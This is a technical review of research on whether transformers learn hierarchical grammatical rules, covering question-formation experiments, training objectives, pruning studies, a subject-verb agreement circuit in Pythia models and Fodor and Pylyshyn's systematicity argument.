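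A transformer can handle nested brackets if the depth has a limit. One layer could match the innermost brackets, the next layer the brackets around them, and so on, so a fixed number of levels would need only a fixed number of layers. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (2021) proves that transformers can recognise and generate balanced strings of limited depth. But a single layer is impractical even for shallow nesting. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer needs vectors whose size grows in proportion to the length of the input, even with only two kinds of brackets and limited depth.

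Results about unlimited depth depend on their mathematical assumptions. The 2021 proof was a response to Michael Hahn's 2020 result that transformers cannot process balanced brackets of unlimited depth. However, Weiss and colleagues report a RASP program that recognises such brackets for any number of bracket types. RASP puts almost no restrictions on what a feed-forward network can compute at each position, so its programs can rely on more precision than a real network of fixed size has.

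Limited depth is enough for most sentences that people say or write, so the theory gives no reason to think that transformers can't build the nested phrases in ordinary English. But these proofs are about what some choice of weights can compute, not what training produces, so they aren't evidence that trained transformers build such phrases.

### What a better test would need

Even centre embedding can have a flat solution. In the example above, three nouns come before three verbs, and the first verb goes with the last noun, the second verb with the second noun, and the third verb with the first noun. RASP can reverse a sequence with one `select` and one `aggregate`, so pairing words in this mirrored order needs no stack. The transformers in SLOG scored 0% on deep centre embedding, but if they had passed, they could have done so by counting.

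Mixing constructions makes shortcuts of this kind harder to use. In "The cat that the dog that barked saw froze", the dog barked, the dog saw the cat, and the cat froze. The sentence has three verbs but only two nouns, so pairing them in mirror-image order gives the wrong answer. Bruns's "ignore" rule doesn't help either, because the sentence has no prepositions. Test writers could also add prepositional phrases inside the relative clauses, so that neither the first noun nor the nearest one is reliably the subject.

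Suppose a test nests three constructions: prepositional phrases, relative clauses like "that barked", and relative clauses like "that the dog saw". If each of five levels can hold any of the three, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations but only three recursive rules to learn. If a model had seen only a few shallow combinations in training and interpreted the rest correctly, nested rules would be a much better explanation than memorised patterns.

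Passing a harder test would still not prove that a model uses nested rules. A model can pass any test that has a maximum depth with some finite set of flat patterns, and one instruction may replace many patterns, as the "ignore" rule does for PPs. A harder test can make success without nesting less likely, but the tests in COGS and ReCOGS do little of this. Success on the object-to-subject PP test would be evidence that a model reuses a rule across positions, and success on deeper PPs would be evidence that it can repeat a step more often than in training, but a model could do both without ever treating "the cat on the mat" as a unit.

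## When do transformers learn hierarchical rules instead of word-order rules?

Small transformers can learn a hierarchical rule instead of a word-order rule when both fit their training examples. They are more likely to do so if they are trained to predict whole sentences, and if those sentences are varied and include relative clauses that interrupt the main clause. Continuing training long after the models have mastered the training examples often helps too. Even under these conditions, results differ between runs. Most of the tests also score only one word of the answer.

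### One training set, two rules

The usual test is question formation, which turns a statement into a yes-or-no question by moving an auxiliary verb, such as "does", to the front:

```
statement   My walrus does move the dogs that do wait.
question    Does my walrus move the dogs that do wait?
```

Two rules give this result. The hierarchical rule moves the main verb's auxiliary, and the linear rule moves the first auxiliary in the sentence. They give different results when a relative clause modifies the subject:

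```
statement           My walrus who doesn't sing does move.
hierarchical rule   Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?
linear rule         Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?
```

Chomsky used such questions to argue that people have an inborn bias towards hierarchy. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (DuSell and Cotterell, 2025) cites a 1987 study in which children consistently followed the hierarchical rule. The children had probably heard very few sentences that rule out the linear rule, though some linguists dispute this.

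The standard dataset has 100,000 training examples. In half of them, the model turns a statement into a question, and the statement's subject never has a relative clause. In the other half, the model copies the statement, and some subjects have relative clauses. So training includes the tested structure, unlike in COGS, but no questions formed from it. The test scores the first word of the question. The hierarchical rule gets 100%, the linear rule gets 0%, and choosing at random between the sentence's two auxiliaries gets about 50%.

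The design compares only two rules, but other rules can also produce the correct answers. For example, a model could skip the first auxiliary after "who" or "that" and move the next one. This rule gives the right first word in both examples above without grouping "my walrus who doesn't sing" into a phrase. A high score therefore shows that a model is not using the linear rule, but not that it builds nested phrases.

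### Early failures and late success

In 2020 R. Thomas McCoy, Robert Frank and Tal Linzen tested recurrent encoder-decoder networks on this task. A network whose computations followed the correct syntax trees of both the statement and the question produced the right first word 99% of the time. A network designed to learn nested structure on its own scored 5%, and marking the phrases with brackets didn't make standard networks generalise hierarchically. Petty and Frank (2021) and Mueller and colleagues (2022) then found that transformers trained from scratch followed the linear rule.

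Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, argued that earlier researchers had stopped training too early. Researchers commonly stop when accuracy on familiar kinds of sentence no longer improves. Murty and colleagues trained decoder-only transformers for 300,000 steps, from ten random starting points. Average accuracy on the new questions rose from below 40% at the usual stopping point to a little under 90% by the end. They call this structural grokking, after "grokking", in which a network begins to handle new examples long after it has fitted its training examples.

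They found the same delay in tense reinflection, where a model changes "My zebra by the yaks swam" to "My zebra by the yaks swims". The linear rule makes the verb agree with the nearest noun, "yaks", and so gives "swim", an attraction error. Average accuracy rose from below 50% to a little under 80%.

Among models with 2 to 10 layers, those of medium depth passed the test most often. They were also the most tree-structured, as measured by how closely a network that combines words along a tree can approximate the transformer's computations. But even in models that failed the test, the trees that best matched the computations were close to the correct syntax. Processing sentences in a tree-like way is therefore not enough to make a model use the hierarchical rule.

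### Predicting the whole sentence

Murty and colleagues' transformers also differed from the earlier ones in their training objective, the quantity that training tries to improve. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, compared five objectives:

- **Language modelling:** predict every word of the statement and the question.
- **Sequence-to-sequence:** read the statement with an encoder and predict the question with a decoder.
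- **Prefix language modelling:** use a single decoder, but train only on predicting the question.
- **Classification:** choose the auxiliary that should come first.
- **Cloze completion:** fill gaps in the question where an auxiliary could stand.

The experiments used five tasks: question formation in English and German, tense reinflection, turning active sentences into passives, and a simple agreement task in which the model chooses the verb after a phrase like "my zebra by the yaks". Language modelling was the only training objective that gave good results on all five. Models trained with it averaged about 76% on English questions and on tense reinflection, and close to 100% on German questions and passives. On every task, at least one of the five runs with this objective scored 100%.

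The passive task is closest to the object-to-subject PP test. In the training examples that require a passive, PPs modify only objects. The test includes sentences like "The zebra upon the yak confused your orangutans", where the linear rule moves the second noun, "yak", and the hierarchical rule moves "orangutans". Models trained with language modelling succeed on this test, which is some evidence that they reuse rules across positions, although the copying examples in their training data included PPs on subjects.

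The first walrus example has 21 tokens, counting punctuation and the marker that asks for a question. Language modelling minimises the loss over all of them:

$$-\log p(s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{21} \log p(s_i \mid s_1, \ldots, s_{i-1})$$

Sequence-to-sequence training teaches the model to predict only the question, which is tokens 12 to 21. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the linear rule may be the simpler way to choose one auxiliary, while hierarchy explains all the words together more simply. In the statement "The dogs that my walrus does see do wait", predicting "do" after "see" requires connecting it with "dogs" across the relative clause. A model that only has to copy the finished statement can do so without any grammar.

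Experiments that changed the copying examples support this explanation. When Ahuja and colleagues removed them, accuracy on English questions fell sharply. Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, trained 50 models on each of several versions of the data. When the data had no copied statements in which a relative clause interrupts the main clause, none of the 50 models learned the hierarchical rule. When all the copied statements were of this kind, most did. The question examples fit both rules, but the rest of the training data contain evidence for hierarchy, so the models' preference for the hierarchical rule isn't purely a built-in bias.

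Predicting the input isn't strictly necessary, however. In an earlier version of their paper, Ahuja and colleagues called it critical to predict both input and output. They softened this claim in the published version because prefix language modelling, which predicts only the output, sometimes also worked. Three of five 12-layer models trained this way got every English test question right. Language modelling isn't sufficient either, since Petty and colleagues' models failed the structural cases of COGS even after pretraining on web text. The effect also appeared in a recurrent network, which learned the hierarchical rule for questions with language modelling but not with sequence-to-sequence training.

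Tense reinflection can also be solved with a word-order rule, because the first noun in every sentence of the dataset is the main verb's subject. Sequence-to-sequence models scored nearly as well as language models on this task, but their computations were much less tree-like. Simple classifiers could recover the words' grammatical categories from the language model's vectors 99% of the time, compared with about 50% for the sequence-to-sequence model. Ahuja and colleagues therefore suspect that the sequence-to-sequence models had learned to make the verb agree with the first noun.

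### Two rules in one network

To find out whether a model contains both rules, Ahuja and colleagues used pruning, which switches off parts of a trained network. Their model for English questions had six layers with eight attention heads each. They gave each head an adjustable gate and trained only the gates, leaving the network's weights unchanged. The training reduced errors on chosen examples, with a penalty for every gate left open. At the end, each head was either fully on or fully off, and the heads left on formed a subnetwork.

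They did this with three choices of examples. These are the results for a model after 15,000 steps, when it still got most of the new questions wrong:

| What the pruning rewarded | Accuracy on new questions (%) |
|---|---|
| No pruning | 30 |
| Right answers on the training data | 23 |
| Right answers on 100 of the new questions | 100 |
| Right answers on the training data, wrong ones on those 100 questions | 0 |

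The subnetwork in the last row still got every question of the familiar kind right, as the linear rule would. The same weights could therefore produce either rule's behaviour, depending on which heads were on.

Ahuja and colleagues repeated the pruning throughout training. A linear subnetwork first appeared after about 6,000 steps and a hierarchical one after about 9,000, when the whole model still scored only 5% on the new questions. Both remained until the end of training, while the whole model moved towards the hierarchical rule. The improvement in accuracy long after the hierarchical subnetwork formed thus seems to come from a change in the balance between the two subnetworks.

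These results call for caution because the pruning searched for a subnetwork with the desired behaviour, and 48 heads allow $2^{48}$ (about 280 trillion) subnetworks. Pruning failed on networks with random weights, but this is a weak control because those networks had learned nothing. A better control added 10,000 training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule. Pruning then found no linear subnetwork, even with 128 different settings. In models with one head per layer, pruning generally found neither a hierarchical nor a linear subnetwork, although the whole models averaged about 70% on the new questions. A model can therefore generalise without separate subnetworks.

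### Simplicity against fit

Ahuja and colleagues explain the preference for hierarchy with a Bayesian comparison of grammars. A grammar $G$ has a posterior probability, given data $D$, that depends on two things:

$$p(G \mid D) \propto p(D \mid G)\,p(G)$$

The prior, $p(G)$, is higher for simpler grammars, which have fewer categories and rules. The likelihood, $p(D \mid G)$, measures fit and is higher for a grammar that gives little probability to sentences missing from the data.

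The comparison is mainly between context-free grammars, whose rules build phrases, and regular grammars, whose rules each write one word and name the state that comes next. Here are two small grammars for sentences like "The cat on the mat froze", with word classes in place of words:

```
context-free                    regular
S  → NP V     Det → det         S → det A
NP → Det N    N   → noun        A → noun B
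NP → NP PP    P   → prep        B → prep S
PP → P NP     V   → verb        B → verb
```

The regular grammar handles any number of PPs with a loop from B back to S. It needs half as many rules, because noun phrases before the verb occur in only one position. If the verb also takes objects, a regular grammar has to repeat the noun-phrase rules for each position, since its state must record whether the verb has already occurred. The context-free grammar can reuse the rules it has:

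| Sentence pattern | Context-free rules | Regular rules |
|---|---|---|
| NP verb | 8 | 4 |
| NP verb NP | 9 | 8 |
| NP verb NP NP | 10 | 12 |

Suppose each extra rule halves the prior and both grammars fit equally well. For the pattern with one noun phrase, the regular grammar is $2^4 = 16$ times as probable as the context-free one. For the pattern with three noun phrases, the context-free grammar is $2^2 = 4$ times as probable as the regular one. Adding optional adjectives to noun phrases requires two more context-free rules but three more regular ones, which raises the context-free grammar's advantage to $2^3 = 8$. The benefit of a shared category therefore grows with type diversity, as Moisio and colleagues' results would suggest.

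Ahuja and colleagues made this comparison for the simple agreement task, using grammars that also specify singular and plural. One dataset had 120 sentence types (sequences of word classes) and the other had 12. They added a grammar that memorises every type and a one-state grammar that lets any word class follow any other. The table gives natural logarithms, so higher (less negative) totals are better:

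| Grammar | Prior, 120 types | Fit | Total | Prior, 12 types | Fit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free | −367 | −639 | **−1006** | −169 | −34 | −203 |
| Regular | −619 | −616 | −1235 | −190 | −30 | −220 |
| Memorising | −4567 | −574 | −5141 | −281 | −30 | −311 |
| One-state | −58 | −2297 | −2355 | −51 | −121 | **−172** |

The memorising grammar has the best fit. It gives each of the 120 types a probability of 1/120, and $120 \times \ln(1/120) \approx -574$. But it requires a separate rule for every type, so its prior is extremely low. On the varied data, the context-free grammar fits slightly worse than the regular one but is much simpler. The narrow data have too little structure to justify the added complexity of either, so the one-state grammar has the highest posterior probability.

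Transformers trained on 50,000 sentences from the dataset with 120 types nearly always chose the verb form required by the hierarchical rule. Those trained on the same number of sentences from the dataset with 12 types chose it about half the time, which shows no preference for either rule. Making verbs agree with the first noun can't fully explain the success on varied data, because that shortcut gets all the verbs right in only 33% of the test sentences and the transformers did substantially better.

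The account is less secure than the totals make it appear. When Ahuja and colleagues used an automatic search to simplify the grammars, the context-free grammar's lead over the regular one on the varied data shrank from 229 to 67. The result on the narrow data also depends on counting each sentence type only once, which they did to model structures rather than frequencies. Counting each type twice would double the fit terms, and the context-free grammar would then win with −237 against −293 for the one-state grammar, although the transformers showed no preference for hierarchy. They also tested many versions of the prior, but changing the prior doesn't address how sentence types are counted.

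They describe their result as a correlation and don't claim that the transformers contain such grammars. They also say it is still unclear why hierarchical generalisation comes so late.

### Why runs disagree

Qin and colleagues suggest that the delay depends on the mix of training examples, some of which favoured the hierarchical rule and others the linear one. When one kind dominated, models usually settled on the corresponding rule without a long transition. With mixed data, accuracy on the new questions often swung during training, even though accuracy on familiar ones stayed at 100%. The runs that became stable ended at either 0% or 100%. An average such as 76% can therefore come from a mixture of complete successes, complete failures and unstable runs.

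Variety in syntactic structure had a separate effect. Qin and colleagues changed the number of distinct syntax trees among the copied statements, which all had an interrupting relative clause. With fewer than 5 trees, the models applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had seen. With 5 to 20, training was unstable, and with at least 50, the models reliably learned the general hierarchical rule. But when 99% of the copied statements lacked interrupting clauses, more variety in the remaining 1% made the models settle on the linear rule.

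Research on other tasks also suggests that late generalisation (grokking) depends on the data. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) reports that, with enough examples of combining facts, models trained only until training accuracy levels off do as well as models trained much longer. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) found no sign of grokking in tests with images.

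DuSell and Cotterell trained much smaller transformers, with about 200,000 parameters, and stopped training early. The models gave the right first word of the new questions an average probability of 64.5%, but the whole correct question only 0.5%. They gave the whole question produced by the linear rule 11.2%, so most of the probability went to answers that followed neither rule exactly. A first-word score can therefore greatly overstate what a model has learned. On a version of tense reinflection that uses "do" and "does", the models preferred the linear rule by 85% to 15%. Because training stopped early, these results don't contradict Murty and colleagues' finding that longer training helps.

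A stack-like layer can keep several possible analyses of a sentence open at once. Replacing one attention layer with such a layer raised the probability of the whole correct question to 32%, without syntax trees in the training data. The new models still slightly favoured the linear rule for tense, so a built-in way to track unfinished phrases makes hierarchical generalisation more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

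All these models learned tiny artificial versions of English or German; Qin and colleagues' vocabulary had 72 words. Pretraining on ordinary text appears to strengthen the preference for hierarchical rules. In Mueller and colleagues' 2022 experiments, T5 moved the correct noun in every test sentence of the passive task. Mueller and Linzen (2023) found that encoder-decoder transformers acquired a hierarchical bias from pretraining on either Wikipedia or speech to children, but needed far less of the speech to children.

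## Do language models contain reusable modules for grammar?

Language models contain some reusable parts for grammar. In one pretrained model, 18 neurons and one attention head carry to the verb most of the information about whether its subject is singular or plural. They do this for new nouns, new verbs and several kinds of sentence. The evidence for a module that builds noun phrases is much weaker.

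### What would count as a module

A module for the prepositional-phrase (PP) rule would have to pass three tests. It should be necessary, so that disabling it stops the model from interpreting PPs. It should be sufficient, so that changing its activity alone changes the interpretation. And the same part of the network should apply the rule to any words, and to subjects as well as objects.

In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) distinguish specialisation from reuse. A network specialises if it has different weights for different functions, and it reuses a module if the same weights perform a function wherever the task needs it. A network with one rule for prepositional phrases in objects and a separate copy for those in subjects would show specialisation without reuse.

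All three tests require an intervention, and most studies of grammar in language models don't include one. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in transformer language models. Of the 140 that examined models' internal workings, 79% reported clear evidence of syntactic knowledge. But the review classed only 19% of studies as using interventions and the rest as purely observational. A typical observational study recovers grammatical information from a model's vectors, as Yao and Koller did with BART, without showing that the model uses it.

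The literature is also hard to summarise. The 140 articles used more than 80 methods, which left too few comparable studies for Graichen and colleagues to combine. BERT and its variants account for 58% of the results in the review, and 69% of the articles cover only English. Studies with null results may also be less likely to be published.

### Two copies of addition

Csordás and colleagues looked for modules using pruning similar to Ahuja and colleagues', but their masks keep or remove individual weights instead of whole attention heads. The weights a mask keeps for one part of the task are the candidate module for that part.

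In their simplest test of reuse, a network received four numbers, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, and had to give the last two digits of $a+b$ and of $c+d$. One addition module, used twice, would be enough. They found the weights needed for $a+b$ and removed them. In a feed-forward network, accuracy on $a+b$ fell from 100% to 20%, but accuracy on $c+d$ was still 94%. In a recurrent network, accuracy was 2% on $a+b$ and 100% on $c+d$, so both networks had learned addition separately for each pair of numbers.

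Csordás and colleagues suggest that this happens because sharing would require the network to bring both pairs of numbers to the same place in the same format and then send the results to different outputs. This is hard to learn in these networks because the weights that move the numbers also transform them. It should be easier in transformers, which apply the same weights at every position and use attention to move information, but the addition experiment didn't include them.

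In a test on SCAN, Csordás and colleagues first trained a transformer and a recurrent network on a random sample of all the commands, so that both could handle the whole task. They then trained masks, which remove some of a network's weights, on restricted sets of commands, including one in which "jump" occurs only on its own. That set still contains commands like "walk twice", so a network with one general rule for "twice" should keep it after masking and still handle "jump twice". Accuracy on the combinations missing from the restricted sets fell sharply, and Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks had weights for particular combinations of words. The result is weaker evidence about the rule for "twice" itself, because the mask could also have removed weights connected with "jump". In the recurrent network, it removed almost half of the output layer's weights for JUMP.

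Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023) object in *Break It Down* that this approach looks for the weights behind parts of a dataset and never for a specific operation, such as a general "repeat". They trained networks on tasks that combine two conditions and then looked for a subnetwork for each condition. In one language task, a small four-layer BERT had to find the odd one out among four sentences. Three had a singular subject and a singular verb, and the fourth broke one of these conditions, as in "the picture by the ministers interest people".

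If the network checks the subject and the verb separately, removing the subnetwork for subjects should mainly hurt performance on sentences with the wrong subject. This is generally what happened, and more reliably in pretrained models than in models trained from scratch. (Three of the results, which also include image tasks, were no stronger than in networks with random weights.)

This is evidence of specialisation but not of reuse, because Lepori and colleagues didn't test whether the subnetwork for subjects also works in other constructions. Recognising a plural noun and recognising a plural verb also involve different words, so it would be more surprising if they depended on exactly the same weights. Lepori and colleagues leave open how such modules relate to compositional generalisation.

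### A circuit for subject-verb agreement

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, tested reuse much more directly. They looked for a circuit (a small set of network components responsible for a particular behaviour) that makes the verb agree with its subject when a prepositional phrase separates them. They studied pythia-1b, a decoder-only model with about a billion parameters, and ten training runs of the smaller pythia-410m.

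Their measurements use pairs of sentence beginnings that differ only in the number of the subject. Call "The key to the cabinet" the base sentence, $b$, and "The keys to the cabinet" the source sentence, $s$. The agreement gap is the average difference in log probability between the two verb forms:

$$G^b = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(\text{is} \mid b)}{p(\text{are} \mid b)}\right], \qquad G^s = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(\text{is} \mid s)}{p(\text{are} \mid s)}\right]$$

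The average covers many such pairs. In half of them, the base sentence is the plural one and the verb forms are reversed. In a model that has learned agreement, $G^b$ is positive and $G^s$ is negative.

To measure whether a set of components $C$ is necessary, Yao and colleagues replace its activity with its average over many sentences, which erases the information about this particular sentence:

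$$\mathrm{Nec}(C) = \frac{G^b - G^{C \leftarrow \mathrm{avg}}}{G^b}$$

To measure whether it is sufficient, they run the model on the base sentence but give $C$ the activity it has on the source sentence:

$$\mathrm{Suff}(C) = \frac{G^b - G^{C \leftarrow s}}{G^b - G^s}$$

A necessity of 100% means that, without $C$, the model has no preference for the correct verb. A sufficiency of 100% means that changing $C$ alone has the same effect as changing "key" to "keys".

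The models learned agreement early. At step 512 of 143,000 in training, they still preferred singular verbs whatever the subject. By step 2,000, pythia-1b chose the correct verb for both sentences in 99.0% of pairs, and the median for the smaller models was 96.9%.

The circuit kept changing long after that. At step 2,000, it took about 555 neurons (single units inside a layer's feed-forward network) at the subject of the sentence to reach 50% on both measures in pythia-1b. By step 8,000 it took 42, and by the end of training it took 31. The main attention head also changed, from one in layer 15 to one in layer 13. Six of the ten smaller models also had a different main head by the end of training. This is the reverse of Ahuja and colleagues' pruning experiments, where two subnetworks persisted while the model's behaviour changed.

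For the final version of pythia-1b, Yao and colleagues reduced the circuit to 18 neurons and one head, which work in three stages:

1. Ten neurons in layers 1 to 12 respond at the subject if it is a plural noun. They are almost inactive for singular nouns and for words that aren't nouns.
2. The head in layer 13 carries this information to the position where the model predicts the verb.
3. Eight neurons in layers 14 and 15 adjust the probabilities of the verb forms. Three of them favour the correct form and five favour the wrong one.

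The full model has an agreement gap of 3.48 on the base sentences, which makes the correct verb about 32 times as probable as the wrong one. Averaging out the circuit reduces the gap to 0.76, and giving it the activity from the source sentences changes the gap to −2.29:

$$\mathrm{Nec} = \frac{3.48 - 0.76}{3.48} \approx 78\%, \qquad \mathrm{Suff} = \frac{3.48 - (-2.29)}{3.48 - (-3.48)} \approx 83\%$$

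After the swap, the model gives "are" about ten times the probability of "is" as the next word following "The key to the cabinet", although the words haven't changed. The head's output is a vector of 256 numbers, but one direction in that space accounts for essentially all of its effect on agreement.

By the end of training, Pythia-1b's accuracy on agreement had fallen slightly to 94.8%, or about 10 errors in 192 test pairs. The errors occurred when the noun in the prepositional phrase differed in number from the subject, as in "The key to the cabinets are", so they look like attraction errors.

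### Other words and other sentences

The researchers found the circuit with sentences like "The guard near the doctors", using 16 different subjects and six verb forms, such as "is" and "were". They then tested the same 18 neurons and head on other material. These are the results in per cent, with a dash where they reported only sufficiency:

| Test | Example | Necessity | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
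| Original pattern | The guard near the doctors | 78 | 83 |
| 13 new subjects | The nurse near the doctors | – | 82 |
| 36 new pairs of verb forms | The guard near the doctors runs | – | 85 |
| Relative clause, subject missing | The guard that liked the doctor | 86 | 89 |
| Relative clause, object missing | The guard that the doctor liked | 76 | 80 |
| Nothing between subject and verb | The guard | 67 | 78 |
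| Sentences from Wikipedia | The origins of Imagism | 73 | 82 |
| Adverb before the verb | The guard near the doctors often | – | 42 |

Yao and colleagues also took the circuit's activity from a sentence with a relative clause and inserted it into a sentence with a PP. Sufficiency was 95% or 97%, depending on the type of relative clause. The circuit therefore represents number in a similar way in both constructions, and there would be no reason to expect this if they used two separate copies of an agreement rule. Activity from the shortest sentences, such as "The guard", transferred less well, with a sufficiency of 53% to 59% in the other constructions.

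The circuit clearly fails when an adverb comes before the verb. The full model still scored the correct verb higher after "often", with an agreement gap of 3.70, so components outside the circuit must have produced much of that gap. Yao and colleagues suggest that the eight neurons of the last stage may be specific to verbs that come right after a noun phrase. A fully general agreement module would work with or without the adverb.

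This is good evidence that the model reuses an agreement mechanism across words and constructions. But the mechanism carries just one distinction, singular or plural, from one word to another, so it isn't a rule for building noun phrases. It doesn't represent that the key belongs to the cabinet, and it starts from the noun "key", with no sign of a unit for the whole phrase "the key to the cabinet". The study also doesn't explain how the head finds "key" rather than "cabinet".

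A flat solution could find the right noun in all of these tests by choosing the first noun that doesn't belong to a preposition. This works even when a prepositional phrase comes first, as in "At the office, the guard near the doctors". Bruns's program uses nearly the same instruction. A harder test would be to predict the verb inside a relative clause, as in "The guard that the doctors like", where the subject of "like" is the second noun. If the same circuit handled both this verb and the main verb, it would have to depend on more than the order of the nouns.

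### How much depends on the method

A circuit may reflect the choices of the people who looked for it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge making several judgement calls. They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on agreement, manually added a few that another method had identified, then cut the list from 21 to 18. They excluded the first layer's feed-forward network because disabling it damaged the model's predictions in general. They also concentrated on one route through the model, although a second head and some neurons at the preposition carry information about number too.

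The choice of neurons is fairly robust. Two other ways of estimating the neurons' effects also placed all 18 among the top 35. One of these methods shared 42 of its top 50 neurons with the original ranking but only 356 of its top 1,024, so a larger circuit would have depended much more on the method. The researchers also left the circuit alone and replaced the activity of the other neurons in the relevant layers with their activity on randomly chosen sentences. The agreement gap barely changed, even when the subjects of those sentences had the opposite grammatical number.

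It is less clear how far the circuit generalises to other models. In the ten smaller models, the leading head at the end of training was in a different place each time, between layers 16 and 23. The number of subject neurons needed to reach 50% on both measures ranged from 6 to 255, with the highest figure coming from a run that had a setback late in training. A few attention heads in late layers carried most of the information in every run, but Yao and colleagues worked out a complete circuit of neurons only for pythia-1b. The objection that circuits depend on the template is also partly right, given the result with adverbs.

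### Separate neurons for hierarchical and linear rules?

Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025), in *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*, looked for a broader kind of specialisation. They tested six pretrained models, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on ordinary sentences and on sentences that follow artificial rules about word positions. Each model saw ten labelled examples and then had to judge whether a new sentence was grammatical. The tests included sentences like these:

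| Type of grammar | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | a woman reads a chapter | a woman reads chapter a |
| Linear ("doesn't" must be the fifth word) | a woman reads a doesn't chapter | a woman reads a chapter doesn't |
| Hierarchical, with invented words | a wug ungos the snorfle | a wug ungos snorfle the |

The largest model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, judged 96% to 98% of the hierarchical English sentences correctly, but only 61% to 81% of the linear ones. For each grammar, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues then identified the 1% of neurons that most affected the answer. In English, Italian and Japanese, these sets overlapped much more between two hierarchical grammars than between a hierarchical and a linear one.

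Disabling the neurons for hierarchical grammars lowered accuracy on hierarchical sentences significantly more than disabling the neurons for linear grammars did. On linear sentences in English and Italian, however, the effects of disabling the two sets didn't differ significantly, so the neurons for linear grammars don't clearly form a separate mechanism.

The experiment with invented words tested whether the neurons merely respond to familiar text. The neurons for hierarchical English overlapped strongly with those for the invented sentences, and disabling the English ones also lowered accuracy on the invented sentences. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues conclude that the neurons respond to hierarchical structure in an abstract way.

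That conclusion is too strong, because the task doesn't require hierarchy. All the incorrect sentences from the hierarchical English grammars end in an article. A model can detect this without grouping words into phrases, since English sentences almost never end in "a" or "the". This also works for the invented sentences, because they keep the real articles. The neurons may therefore be sensitive to ordinary English word order, regardless of the nouns and verbs. This would still be reuse across words, but it wouldn't show that the models nest phrases.

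### Prepositional phrases inside a small transformer

Kumon and Yanaka come closest to testing for a PP module. They trained small transformers from scratch on sentences in which PPs modify only direct objects. The models either translated the sentences into Japanese or wrote formulas like those in COGS. In the test sentences, PPs modified recipients ("The friend gave the girl in the room a hat") or subjects ("The friend in the room broke a cup").

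The researchers then used pruning to look for subnetworks that did better than the whole model. These are the average accuracies in per cent:

| | Recipients, translation | Recipients, formulas | Subjects, translation | Subjects, formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 47.0 | 55.3 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Subnetwork | 91.4 | 91.2 | 57.0 | 12.4 |

The whole models almost never correctly translated sentences with a prepositional phrase attached to the subject, yet part of the same network, isolated by pruning, could translate more than half of them. However, as in Ahuja and colleagues' experiments, the pruning used examples of the same kind of sentence being tested, so the models didn't find these solutions on their own.

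To find out how the subnetworks worked, Kumon and Yanaka erased grammatical information from the vectors in every layer. Their method leaves most other information intact but changes the vectors so that a linear classifier can no longer use them to predict, for example, where phrases begin and end. Erasing all information about phrase boundaries reduced accuracy to almost zero, so the subnetworks depended on syntax.

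Kumon and Yanaka next erased only the information about PPs that modify recipients. A subnetwork that relied on the PP rule should then have failed completely, but accuracy fell only partway. The subnetwork must have had another way to get many of the answers right, which they call a non-compositional solution. In the translation task, this solution seems to have appeared within the first 200 of 500 passes through the training data, while the part that depended on syntax continued to improve.

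Erasing the information about PPs on subjects hurt accuracy for subjects almost as much as erasing all phrase boundaries. Erasing the information about PPs on direct objects raised accuracy considerably, especially for formulas. This fits the idea that the network had learned something like Kim and Linzen's object-only rule, and that this rule suppressed some ability to interpret PPs elsewhere.

In a last experiment, Kumon and Yanaka added training sentences with relative clauses on both recipients and direct objects. The whole model's accuracy on PPs on recipients rose by about 40%. Most of this gain disappeared when they erased the information about PPs on recipients, so the improvement depended on syntactic information, which Moisio and colleagues' accuracy scores couldn't show. This still doesn't establish that the model builds nested phrases, because a network can mark where a single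 PP begins and ends without a recursive rule.

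## How could a network represent a phrase built from parts?

A network can represent "the cat on the mat" as a single table of numbers by multiplying a vector for each word by a vector for its role and adding the results. A simple calculation then recovers each word. Large language models seem to encode short sentences in roughly this way, and editing the encoding changes their behaviour as expected. It is less clear whether they also encode phrases inside phrases this way, or whether this encoding makes a model interpret new sentences correctly.

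### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

The argument that Fodor and Pylyshyn made in 1988, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, is about human thought:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. The best explanation is that thoughts consist of symbols with constituents. Both thoughts have the same parts in different arrangements, and mental processes are sensitive to the arrangement.
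3. If a neural network lacks constituents, it can't explain why thought is systematic. If it has them, it merely implements a symbol system.
4. So neural networks don't offer an alternative to the symbolic theory of the mind.

Fodor and Pylyshyn support the first premise by comparing knowing a language with memorising a phrase book. Someone can learn one page of a phrase book without the others, but no native speaker understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". They also cite evidence from Steven Pinker that children never go through a stage in which noun phrases have different internal structures as subjects and as objects. Transformers trained on COGS end up in such a state, although noun phrases differ in the same way in their training data.

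The second premise needs an extra assumption, because constituents alone don't guarantee systematicity. The system also has to use the same categories in different positions. For example, a symbol system whose only rule for prepositional phrases lets them modify objects has constituents, but it can't interpret "The cat on the mat froze", where the phrase modifies the subject. Fodor and Pylyshyn's derivation works because "John" and "the girl" are both noun phrases, and a noun phrase can occur on either side of the verb.

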